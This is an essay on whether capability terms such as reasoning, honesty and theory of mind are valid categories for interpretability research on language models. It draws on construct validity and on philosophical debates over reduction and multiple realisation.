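# Whether capability categories are valid for explaining the internal mechanisms of AI systems

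## Capability categories, tests and internal mechanisms

Capability categories are the general terms researchers use to group and score the performance of AI systems. Examples include reasoning, honesty, deception and theory of mind, which is the capacity to work out what other people believe and want. The terms come from psychology and everyday speech. Evaluators apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report that one model reasons better than another or has some theory of mind. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of the same models to find the parts that produce the performance. They often use the same terms, and so look for the mechanism of reasoning or the internal sign of a lie. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the terms are good enough for that use.

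A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the transformer, the dominant design, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position. Both add their results to the existing vector. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody specifies in advance what the finished network will compute. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone knows about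 how they do it.

### From test items to a capability claim

Claims about capability usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, plus the claim that its makers draw from the result. It uses GSM8K, a widely adopted set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which means an answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key. People then report a higher average score as an improvement in the model's "reasoning".

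Inferring a capability from answers to GSM8K's problems takes several steps. The problems are a sample from a much larger set that could have been written. Solving them also takes more than one skill. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced GSM8K, attributes their difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and it gives its own model a calculator because arithmetic errors could also lower the score. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but are more cautious when readers extend the result to logical reasoning in general.

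Reasoning is a construct, an attribute that testers infer from results rather than observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct it is named after. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of attributes such as personality, which cannot be measured directly.

The practical driving test is a familiar case. The construct is competence at the wheel, and the examiner sees perhaps forty minutes of it.

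- Content validity concerns coverage. A test on quiet streets at noon leaves out motorways, rain and darkness, all of which belong to competent driving.
- Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Candidates who pass comfortably should also get good ratings from instructors who have watched them for months.
- Discriminant validity is independence from other constructs, once the target is held fixed. Two equally competent drivers should get the same mark even if one of them is calmer in front of examiners.

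A driving examiner and an instructor might agree closely because both reward confidence, in which case their agreement would be little evidence of driving ability. The discriminant check is especially hard to apply to a reasoning benchmark. Two models that reason equally well should score equally even if one follows formatting instructions better, but checking this requires an independent way to tell that they reason equally well.

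Cognitive scientists express a related caution when they distinguish performance (what a system does on an occasion) from competence (the underlying capacity). Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply this distinction to both successes and failures. A model may succeed without the capacity because the test items appeared in its training data, or because a superficial pattern in the questions correlates with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity. They recommend using new test items and controlled comparisons, and also examining the mechanism.

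### From a behaviour to a named component

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon to be explained, called the explanandum. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the search for a mechanism typically begins with behaviour, because researchers have to characterise the explanandum before they can explain it.

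Grammatical agreement is a simple example. After "The keys to the cabinet", an English speaker continues with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model gets this right. She writes many such sentences, some with singular and some with plural subjects, and looks for activations that differ between the two groups. She then alters those activations. If the model starts to produce the wrong verb forms, she concludes that it was relying on those activations and labels them "subject number". Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment of this kind, in which Lasri and colleagues impaired a model's agreement by erasing number information from its activations.

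Barez and colleagues describe one large branch of this research in which a capability is defined as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and a proposed mechanism succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. This is harmless for subject number, because grammar determines which sentences belong in the dataset. For "reasoning", whoever builds the dataset has to decide what counts as reasoning, and any imprecision in that decision carries over into the explanation.

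Five tools recur in this work, and they support claims of different strength.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. Its accuracy on new examples measures the property's decodability. High decodability shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a component to produce its output. The researcher replaces the component's activation with its value from a run on a different input, such as a sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one, and measures how the output changes. If the verb form changes, that is direct causal evidence that the component affects the choice of verb form on those inputs, but it doesn't show what else the component does.

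A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. They test whether the circuit is necessary by removing it and checking whether performance drops. They also measure its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces when they replace the activations outside it with those from a reference run. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour, and that components outside it may handle edge cases or provide backup.

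Another problem is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. Sparse autoencoders address this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector *h* as a weighted sum of a few of them, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary and almost every entry of *z* is zero. Researchers name a direction after inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly. The method can find candidate units that nobody thought to look for, but each name remains a hypothesis until interventions support it.

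Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction *v* to its activations *h* as it runs, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. If the model then refuses more requests, the direction can influence refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete account of it.

### Three questions about "reasoning"

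Researchers who announce that they have found a model's reasoning circuit are making three claims at once: that the test items measure reasoning, that reasoning is one kind of thing inside the model, and that "reasoning" is the correct label for the component. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

Whether a test measures reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, and Millière and Buckner set out several incompatible definitions. On Paul Boghossian's demanding account, a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. That seems to require beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether language models have any. Nicholas Shea instead distinguishes two kinds of computation. One depends on the particular content, as when a model completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" because the phrase appeared often in its training data. The other applies the same procedure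 whatever the content, as in inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Looser accounts, designed with animals in mind, also count flexible judgements of similarity as reasoning, so the same test score can be good evidence of reasoning in this sense and no evidence of it in Boghossian's.

Suppose everyone agrees that reasoning means using content-independent procedures, and careful tests with unfamiliar items show a model using them. The measurement is then valid, but the model may still have no single mechanism for reasoning, just as a valid test of physical fitness doesn't require a single organ that produces fitness. If the tests include syllogisms, word problems and tracking variables in a computer program, the model might handle each with separate machinery. Philosophers discuss this possibility as multiple realisation.

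The experiments that Millière and Buckner report leave open whether a model uses the same mechanisms for different types of reasoning task. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to trace chains of variable assignments in programs, and found attention heads that routed information in the same way regardless of the variables and values. Kim and colleagues found evidence that language models form a content-independent circuit for syllogisms, although world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the two conflict. Each result is evidence for a general procedure within one type of task, but neither study compares a single model's mechanisms across the full range of tasks that evaluators call reasoning.

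Whether reasoning is "one kind of thing" inside a model may depend on the level of description. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms nest inside other mechanisms, and they doubt that a network has one true decomposition independent of what researchers want to explain. Two circuits that share no attention heads might carry out the same procedure at a coarser level. Anyone who claims that reasoning is or is not unified inside a model therefore has to specify the level.

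Even if patching reveals a single set of components that matters to every task in the battery, researchers could be wrong to label it "reasoning", because the tasks have other things in common. All of them might be exam-style questions, for example, or require the model to keep an earlier item available. A component that detected exam questions would be active throughout, and removing it might well lower every score.

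Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal item, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what the item represents. Patching establishes causal facts about the vehicle, whereas a label such as "exam question" or "plural subject" is a claim about content. The label "reasoning" is ambiguous. It could mean that a component carries out part of the reasoning, or that it represents the fact that a problem calls for reasoning, and those claims need different evidence.

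Millière and Buckner describe what would be good evidence for labelling an activation as a representation of subject number. The activation must carry the information, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. To test this, a researcher finds a sentence where the model mistakenly writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and checks whether the probe reads "plural" from the activations. If it does, she shifts the activations towards "singular" and checks whether the model then writes a singular verb. The procedure works because grammar determines the correct answer for every sentence, whereas there is no equally settled standard for when reasoning is present.

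A poor test of a capability is also no reason to think that a model lacks a corresponding internal mechanism. For example, a model might contain a correctly labelled syllogism circuit even if a popular reasoning benchmark mostly measures reading comprehension.

### Two senses of "understanding"

Some disagreements remain even when all the facts about a system are known. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, traces many disputes about whether AI systems understand things to two families of proposals. Model-based accounts define understanding by what is inside a system, such as particular representations or algorithms. Ability-based accounts define it as successful performance, however that performance is produced.

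They illustrate the split with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations and scores 83 per cent on a test. EQUATION uses the Newtonian formula *d* = ½*gt*² and scores only 76 per cent on the same test, because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist called Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding, so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as only indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION, because its internal structure captures the relation between time and distance. The two can agree on every fact about both programs and still disagree about which has the deeper understanding.

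An ability-based theorist who cares about generalisation can side with Dr Decode rather than Dr Benchmark and favour EQUATION, because EQUATION succeeds and LOOK-UP fails when both are given a time that is missing from the table. Her reasons still differ from Dr Decode's, and the difference matters for interpretability. On Dr Decode's account, a researcher who examines the inside of a system is examining its understanding, and could discover that the system never understood at all. On the ability-based account, she is examining the causes of its understanding, so finding an unexpected mechanism would not by itself show that the system doesn't understand.

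Chen and colleagues endorse neither family, and they allow for hybrids and for extra requirements about a system's history or conscious experience. They also find a difficulty with each family. A model-based account has to specify which internal properties count, and their presence alone cannot be enough. If someone regularly misapplied Newton's law, people would hesitate to say she understood it, even if a scan found the law encoded in her brain. An ability-based account has to infer an ability from a finite set of observed successes. EQUATION's successes might reflect an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized ones in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues note that this uncertainty is one reason to look inside a system, even on an ability-based account.

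"Reasoning" has the same double use, since it can name a pattern of success or a type of computation. There are three views of what this means for capability categories. Realists hold that capability terms, at least the good ones, name real internal causes of what a model does. On a second view, behaviour alone justifies the terms, whatever mechanism produces it. Revisionists hold that the present categories fit the systems too poorly to describe their behaviour or name its internal causes, and that researchers must revise or replace them.

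## What it takes to reduce a psychological category to a mechanism

These three views imply different answers to an older question about how the terms of one science relate to those of a more basic one. Psychologists explain behaviour by memories and beliefs, while neuroscientists explain it by cells and the signals between them. A reduction of psychology to neuroscience would use the terms and generalisations of neuroscience to account for those of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* traces the word to the Latin *reducere*, "to bring back". If x reduces to y, then y is more basic, and x depends on it fully or consists of it. Someone who says that a model's reasoning just is the activity of a certain circuit is claiming a reduction. Philosophers disagree about what such a claim requires, and much of the debate starts from a case in physics.

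### Temperature and molecular motion

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) gives the account of reduction that later philosophers amend or reject. Nagel holds that to reduce a higher-level theory to a lower-level one, we must logically derive the higher-level theory's laws from the lower-level theory. The derivation raises no special puzzle if the two theories share a vocabulary, as they did when Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies. It is harder if the higher-level theory has terms that the lower-level theory lacks, as with psychology and circuits or heat and mechanics.

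Nagel works through the Boyle-Charles law for gases, *pV* = *kT*, where *p* is pressure, *V* is volume, *T* is absolute temperature and *k* is a constant for a given amount of gas. Physicists can state and test this law without assuming anything about molecules. To derive it from mechanics, they picture the gas as a large number *N* of tiny elastic balls, each of mass *m*, in a box. A simplified version for a cubic box with sides of length *L* goes like this:

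1. A molecule that hits a wall at speed *v*ₓ and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of 2*mv*ₓ. It returns to the same wall after a time 2*L*/*v*ₓ, so its average force on the wall is *mv*ₓ²/*L*.
2. Adding up the forces from all *N* molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure, *p* = *Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩/*V*, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules.
3. If the molecules move equally in all three dimensions, ⟨*v*ₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨*v*²⟩. Then *pV* = ⅔*NĒ*, where *Ē* = ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule.
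4. The result has the same left-hand side as the Boyle-Charles law. The law follows if ⅔*NĒ* = *kT*, so that temperature is proportional to mean kinetic energy.

The first three steps need only mechanics and some assumptions about the molecules. The equation in the fourth is a bridge law, a statement that links a term of the higher-level theory to a term of the lower-level one. Mechanics alone can't supply it, because a valid derivation can't introduce a substantive term that appears in none of its premises. Nagel therefore sets two formal conditions. "Connectability" requires a link for every higher-level term that the lower-level theory lacks, and "derivability" requires that the higher-level laws follow from the lower-level theory once those links are added.

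Even this textbook case needs qualifications. The bridge law holds for an ideal gas, and a single molecule has no temperature. Radiation in an otherwise empty cavity does have a temperature, although there are no molecules with energy to average. Real gases also depart from the Boyle-Charles law, especially near the point where they turn to liquid. Nagel points out that physicists can derive van der Waals' more accurate law by dropping the assumptions that molecules have negligible size and don't attract each other.

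A person who says that the milk is at 10 °C is not talking about molecules and may never have heard of them, so the bridge law linking temperature to molecular energy doesn't follow from the meaning of "temperature". Nagel thinks that the law can be either a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how physicists set out the theory. If temperature is their only link between molecular energy and laboratory measurement, no experiment could count against the law, and it works as a convention. If they also link the theory to measurements of viscosity and heat flow, the law is a factual hypothesis, because they can calculate the molecular energy without a thermometer and check whether it is proportional to temperature.

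Nagel argues that a bridge law is necessary even if physicists now define temperature as mean molecular energy, because the redefined word is not the one in the Boyle-Charles law. The sentence that then follows from mechanics looks like the old law but means something else. The same applies to capability categories. A researcher could define "deception" as activity along a direction she has found in a model, which would make the identity between the two true by definition. She would still have to show that this activity goes with deception in the sense people had in mind when they asked whether the model deceives.

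Nagel also requires evidence for the lower-level theory beyond the law it was introduced to explain. If the kinetic theory yielded only the Boyle-Charles law, he says, it would be "dead wood". It earned its standing because it connected laws that had seemed independent. One of its quantities is Avogadro's number, which fixes the number of molecules in a given volume of gas. Physicists can calculate it from thermal measurements, from the jittering of particles suspended in a fluid (Brownian movement) and from the structure of crystals, and the values agree. By that standard, a proposed reasoning circuit that accounted perfectly for one set of test answers but predicted no other behaviour would be a weak reduction.

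A successful reduction explains a higher-level phenomenon without showing that it was an illusion. If scientists found the full physical and chemical conditions for headaches, Nagel says, they would have explained headaches, and people would still have them. He also insists that claims about reducibility must specify the date of the theories involved. Thermodynamics reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700. Reduction also isn't always the best use of scientists' time. A physicochemical theory of living things might have helped botanists very little when they most needed a systematic classification of plants.

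### Money and the long disjunction

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, thought the conditions for Nagel's kind of reduction were unlikely to be met. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) discusses every science other than basic physics, and its main example is Gresham's law in economics. The law is roughly that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. Fodor's argument doesn't depend on whether this law is true, since any true generalisation in economics would do.

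1. Take a law of a special science, that *S*₁ situations bring about *S*₂ situations. To reduce it to physics, one needs a physical law that *P*₁ situations bring about *P*₂ situations, and bridge laws that match *S*₁ with *P*₁ and *S*₂ with *P*₂.
2. *P*₁ and *P*₂ must be kinds of physics, which for Fodor means roughly that they are the categories that physical laws are about.
3. Things that belong to one special-science kind often have no interesting physical property in common. People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum (shell beads), by handing over dollar bills, or by signing a cheque.
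4. The physical description that covers all monetary exchanges is therefore a long disjunction, "*P*₁ or *P*₂ or … or *P*ₙ". To support a law, it would also have to cover every system of money that people could invent.
5. Such a disjunction is not a kind of physics, so the statement that links it to money is not a law, and the reduction fails.

The last step depends on a claim about laws. Fodor accepts that it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. He denies that there is a third law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Joining the two laws this way produces a true sentence, but it describes no further regularity in nature. A reader who disagrees can keep the disjunctive law, but then needs some other account of what a kind is.

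Fodor's argument is consistent with every monetary exchange being a physical event, a view he calls token physicalism. Physicists could in principle explain each exchange, but economists need their own categories because physicists' categories group the exchanges differently. Fodor expects psychologists to need their own categories too. Nervous systems may produce the same psychological result through many neurological processes, and a computer might satisfy a psychological description without neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates such multiple realisation with pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitable computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

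Fodor presents his third premise as an empirical bet, and it can fail where the physical differences are superficial. Heavy water contains a different isotope of hydrogen from ordinary water, but the two share the electronic structure that accounts for most of their chemistry. A chemist can reduce what matters about water to that structure and ignore the difference in isotopes. If two different circuits carry out the same procedure, that procedure might likewise be the single lower-level kind that a bridge law needs. Cheques and wampum are a better example for Fodor because nobody knows what their shared physical property would be.

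The argument protects only categories that support generalisations. Fodor's example of a useless category is the class of things that someone has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. The description is clear, but no science has any use for it, because we learn nothing else about an object from knowing that it belongs to the class. Money is a useful category in economics because generalisations such as Gresham's law hold for it even though it takes many physical forms. To defend "theory of mind" as a capability that different models realise differently, one therefore needs a generalisation about theory of mind that holds across those models. Without one, the category may be closer to the Eiffel Tower class than to money.

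Fodor also keeps a role for mechanisms. He thinks the purpose of reduction is to explain how physical processes make events conform to the laws of the special sciences, and that scientists can do this separately for each type of realisation. Doing so may also explain why those laws have exceptions, since some realisations of a kind may lack the physical connection that usually produces the effect.

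### Jade and local reductions

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) accepts multiple realisation but argues that it makes psychological kinds similar to jade. "Jade" is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in composition. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade for some property, and all of them happen to be jadeite. Her results are good evidence about jadeite but give her no particular reason to expect the same of nephrite, so they do not support a law about jade.

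Suppose that pain is one neural state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Fodor holds that the disjunction of these states is too varied to appear in scientific laws, but that pain itself is a legitimate scientific kind. Kim replies that if pain and the disjunction necessarily occur together, evidence can't support generalizations about one any better than about the other. If we can't generalize from human brains to Martian ones, we can't generalize from human pain to Martian pain either. In *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), McClamrock quotes and rejects Kim's conclusion that psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

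Fodor replied in 1997 that Kim had assumed what he needed to prove. Jade is a poor kind because its two minerals behave differently in ways mineralogists care about. Whether pain is like jade depends on whether creatures with different brains obey the same psychological generalisations, and that has to be checked. This seems right, and it suggests testing whether findings about reasoning in one language model, such as that irrelevant details in a question lower its score, also hold in models with different internal machinery. If they keep holding, reasoning is like money, and if they regularly fail to, it is like jade.

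Kim proposes reducing psychology one type of system at a time. Human pain might reduce to a human neural state and octopus pain to an octopus one, each with its own bridge law. This replaces one broad category with several narrow ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* calls it the "local reduction move" and classifies it under new mental typologies. Physicists already do something similar with temperature, where the bridge law for a gas does not apply to radiation.

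It isn't obvious what "local" should mean for a language model. The widest reading would be an architecture, with one bridge law for all transformers. But two transformers that started from different random weights, or learned from different data, may work differently inside. A narrower reading would be one trained network with fixed weights. The bridge law would then cover every copy of those weights, and a company may run many thousands of copies at once. It might not hold after further training, though, so the developers would have to check. An even narrower reading would be one type of task in one network, such as syllogisms in a particular version of a model.

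Narrowing the scope of a bridge law makes it easier to establish but leaves less to infer from it. At the narrowest scope, a researcher has described only how one model produced one answer. Fodor could accept that description without conceding anything, because he already holds that every psychological event is a physical event. A claim to have reduced reasoning to a circuit therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which systems and tasks it covers.

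### Correcting a theory before deriving it

Kim and Fodor both largely accepted Nagel's model of derivation. Other philosophers thought the model failed even for physics, because a true theory can entail only true laws, yet scientists often say they have reduced laws that are strictly false. Galileo held that a falling body near the Earth accelerates at a constant rate, but according to Newton, gravity weakens with height, so the acceleration 100 metres up is about three parts in 100,000 smaller than at the ground. Newton's theory therefore contradicts Galileo's law and can't entail it.

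Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of biology and medicine, proposed a repair in 1967. On his model, scientists first correct the higher-level theory and then derive the corrected version from the lower-level one, using bridge laws where they need them. Galileo's law, for example, becomes the claim that acceleration is very nearly constant over short falls, which does follow from Newton's laws. The corrected version should predict more accurately than the original, and the lower-level theory should explain why the original worked as well as it did. The two versions must also be strongly analogous, because otherwise scientists would have replaced the old theory instead of reducing it.

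Schaffner's repair suits capability categories, since hardly anyone expects the everyday concept of reasoning to match a mechanism in a neural network without revision. Researchers might narrow "reasoning" to the use of content-independent procedures and find a circuit for that. They would then have reduced the narrower category. Whether they had also reduced reasoning would depend on how close the two categories are, and Schaffner's model gives no exact measure of closeness. Someone who counts judgements of similarity as reasoning could reasonably object that the narrower category leaves out a large part of it.

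Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind and neuroscience, treated this matter of degree as a scale. At one end, the new theory reproduces the old one almost exactly, and people keep the old terms. Light turned out to be electromagnetic radiation, for example, and we still say that light exists. Further along, the match is rougher, and scientists revise the old terms. At the far end, nothing in the new theory corresponds well enough to the old terms, and scientists drop them. Chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory gave them reason to conclude that phlogiston didn't exist, rather than explaining what it was.

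Churchland expected beliefs and desires to be eliminated from science, much as phlogiston was. In a 1981 paper he argued that everyday psychology had made little progress since the ancient Greeks and explained almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how people learn. Its defenders answer that it predicts ordinary behaviour remarkably well, and that many of the gaps he complained about concern things it was never meant to explain. Both sides can agree that eliminating a category requires a better theory, since chemists gave up phlogiston when they had a theory that explained combustion better. An interpretability researcher who looks for a model's "honesty" and finds nothing that matches has a reason to doubt the category, but to eliminate it she would also need a replacement that explains what the category was used to explain.

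### Explanation by parts and organisation

From about 2000, philosophers known as the new mechanists abandoned derivation. They had noticed that biologists seldom derive one theory from another. A biologist who explains how a neuron sends a signal describes the parts, what each does, and how they fit together.

The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives some of the reasons for the change. One can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The ideal gas law (the Boyle-Charles law of Nagel's example) lets one calculate that a heated gas will expand, but it only describes the regularity that needs explaining. Nagel's derivation does better because it brings in the molecules. A mechanist would say that the molecules and their collisions explain the regularity,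 and that the derivation is a way of writing that explanation down.

A mechanism's parts have to be organised as well as present. A clock keeps time only if its parts are arranged correctly, whereas the mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains in any arrangement. To explain a psychological capacity, the mechanist breaks it into smaller capacities and looks for the parts responsible for each. Remembering an event, for example, divides into encoding, storage and retrieval, and encoding may divide again if the brain handles the order of events separately from their location.

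To decide whether something is a working part of a mechanism, many mechanists use a test called mutual manipulability. They change the part to see whether the whole behaves differently, then make the whole perform the behavior to see whether the part changes. With a language model, a researcher might patch an attention head and see whether the model's answers to syllogisms get worse, then give the model a new syllogism and see whether the head becomes active. Critics have called the test incoherent because nobody can intervene on a whole without also intervening on its parts. In practice, the second half of the test also requires the researcher to get the model to reason, which she can't do deliberately without some idea of what counts as reasoning. Mechanists therefore still need a definite phenomenon to explain, even though they have given up the bridge law.

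Mechanists have generally offered their view as an alternative to reduction. In *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* (*Organon F*, 2026), Molina Marchese argues that their view is itself a form of reduction. He first sets out the case for a non-reductive reading. On that reading, causes operate among the parts at a single level, and the parts together constitute the whole rather than cause it. The whole also constrains the parts. When a wheel rolls downhill, its atoms make the motion possible, but the rolling determines where each atom goes. The mind might be related to the brain in the same way, in which case no list of brain mechanisms would amount to a mind.

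Molina Marchese doesn't think this rescues the mechanists. He argues that to give general explanations, they have to find recurrent types of mechanism and identify the phenomenon with them. A neuroscientist who locates a type of memory in a type of circuit is treating the memory as identical to the circuit, which is what the reductionists wanted. He regards this commitment as a weakness because brain networks change over time, one part can serve several functions, and several parts can serve the same function. If mechanists respond by loosening their types, he says, their models become useful descriptions, and they can no longer claim to reveal what the phenomenon is. He thinks mechanistic explanation is reductive and the mind probably isn't reducible.

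The weakest step in the argument is the one from recurrent types to identity. A clockmaker can explain how a mantle clock keeps time by pointing to types of part that recur in thousands of clocks, such as springs and escapements. Her explanation doesn't require timekeeping to be identical to clockwork, and it isn't, since quartz watches keep time by other means. Mechanists can explain memory in the same way, and Molina Marchese gives no decisive reason why they must also claim that memory is identical to a mechanism.

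His criticism does apply to statements like "reasoning is this circuit," which are common in interpretability. This statement identifies one type with another, and experiments on one model would be far too little evidence for it. Patching can support the claim that "these heads carry out syllogisms in this model," which relates parts of the model to the whole.

### Ill-defined terms and multiply realised ones

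All these accounts start from a higher-level term whose meaning is already clear. Nagel explicitly requires that the terms of both sciences have unambiguous meanings before anyone asks whether one reduces to the other. These meanings can come from rules of usage or from established procedures. To the extent that the terms lack them, one can hardly tell whether a reduction has taken place.

A bridge law matches a higher-level term *S* with a lower-level term *P*. In Fodor's cases, *S* is clear. People can recognize a monetary exchange, but a physical description covering every such exchange would never end. If *S* is unclear, no discovery about *P* could make the bridge statement true or false, because there is no settled class of cases for *P* to match.

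*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (Sticker, 2026, preprint) gives two examples from established sciences. Chemists have four ways of analysing chemical bonds, which can give incompatible descriptions of the same molecule. Chemists can agree on the molecule's complete quantum state and still disagree about its bonds, because the equations of quantum mechanics don't determine which feature of the state is the bond. Geneticists have several accounts of what a gene is. Some define it as a stretch of DNA that the cell transcribes as a unit, others as any region with a heritable effect on the organism, and decades of molecular research have not led geneticists to settle on one.

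Sticker's general point is that we have to decide what counts as the same result before we can count the ways it can occur. Two dice can total seven in six ways, counting one and six separately from six and one. That number depends on the decision to record the total. If the players record the higher die instead, a one and a six no longer count as the same result as a three and a four, and the question of how many ways there are to throw a seven doesn't come up. Multiple realisation is also a many-to-one relation, so it makes sense only once we have decided what the "one" is.

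Two laboratories might study the same language model and report different circuits for reasoning. If they used the same definition and accept each other's test items, the difference is some evidence that the model realises reasoning in more than one way. But if the first laboratory counted only content-independent inferences as reasoning, and the second also counted judgements of similarity, both explanations may be correct, and the difference is not evidence of multiple realisation because the laboratories were explaining different things.

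In both situations, researchers look for a single mechanism and find several. One way to tell the situations apart is to show the researchers new examples of the model's behaviour before anyone looks inside the model, and ask which ones are reasoning. If they agree on the examples and later find different mechanisms, the category has several realisers. If they can't agree, the problem is in the term.

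A category with multiple realisations may still be sound, as money is. Researchers can explain each realisation separately, and they can make local reductions if they state the scope. They can't assume that a mechanism found in one model will appear in another, or treat its absence as proof that the second model lacks the capacity. If few generalisations hold across the realisers, they should split the category, as Kim advises.

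If a psychological term is ill-defined, nobody can justifiably claim that the capacity it names has been reduced, is irreducible, or is absent from the model, because each claim presupposes a definite capacity. A circuit that accounts for a model's answers on a particular set of problems still explains those answers, and researchers can report it as that. But more experiments of the same kind won't settle whether it is a reasoning circuit, just as a more exact quantum state wouldn't tell chemists which analysis of the chemical bond to use. Someone has to decide what "reasoning" covers, and the findings may help, for example by revealing a distinction that nobody had thought to draw.

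Research can begin without a finished definition. Few sciences would have started if they had needed one, and Nagel concedes that hardly any active science fully meets his requirement. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance in 1866 without knowing what the hereditary factors were, and geneticists have since made much progress with an unsettled concept of the gene. Nagel's own example of temperature suggests a more reasonable standard. Someone who knew temperature only as the reading on a mercury thermometer could make no sense of a substance that melts at 15,000 degrees, because the thermometer would vaporise well below that temperature. Within its range, though, the thermometer gave definite readings, and physicists could extend the concept with other instruments, such as thermocouples, once they knew how the instruments' readings were related.

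By that standard, "reasoning" might already be definite enough for reduction in a limited range of cases. People who disagree about what reasoning is can mostly agree on whether a model has used a content-independent procedure to draw a valid conclusion from two unfamiliar premises. They agree much less about whether judging similarity counts as reasoning. Extending the term to those judgements would require what the physicists had, more than one way of measuring the thing and a good account of how the measurements were related.

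## The view that capability terms name real internal causes

Mercury thermometers and thermocouples give matching readings because temperature affects both the volume of the mercury and the voltage in the thermocouple. This explanation allowed physicists to treat the two instruments as measuring the same quantity. Realists about capability terms want a similar explanation of test scores. If a model does well on several reasoning tests, they think the cause should be an ability that produces the right answers on all of them.

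The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden turned this idea into a definition in "The Concept of Validity" (2004). They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores is not enough. For example, a bathroom scale's readings correlate with height because tall people tend to be heavy, but the scale doesn't measure height because it responds only to weight.

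Borsboom and his co-authors conclude that researchers should validate a test by studying the processes through which the attribute affects the scores. Psychologists can rarely do this, because they can't trace how a personality trait acts in the brain to produce an answer on a questionnaire. Interpretability researchers can record and change any activation between a question and a model's answer. If "reasoning" names an internal cause of high scores, they should be able to find that cause, weaken it and see the scores fall. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about tests of theory of mind. A child and a model may give the same answers to a story about a mistaken belief, but the child may be working out what the character thinks while the model interpolates between similar stories in its training data. The test's validity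 for models therefore depends on the algorithms and representations that produce their answers.

An intervention experiment alone can't show that a benchmark meets Borsboom's definition of validity. Benchmarks usually compare different models, whereas an intervention compares one model with an altered copy of itself. The amount of training data might account for most of the differences between models' scores, but it isn't a component of any model. Conversely, a component might be essential to reasoning in every model but work equally well in all of them, and so explain none of the differences. To show that a benchmark is valid in this sense, a realist has to find the cause inside the models and show that the scores vary with it from model to model. Timo Freiesleben objects to the causal account itself, but the account still clarifies what realists have to prove.

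### Looking for a state that does the job of belief

Searching for a belief inside a computer is hard without knowing what would count as one. Many realists answer that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, a view called functionalism. To apply this view, the philosopher David Lewis described listing what people take for granted about a mental state's causes and effects, then looking for an internal state that fits the list. Similarly, in a club without job titles, someone could find the treasurer by asking who collects the subscriptions and pays the bills. The answer might be one person, three people who share the work, or nobody.

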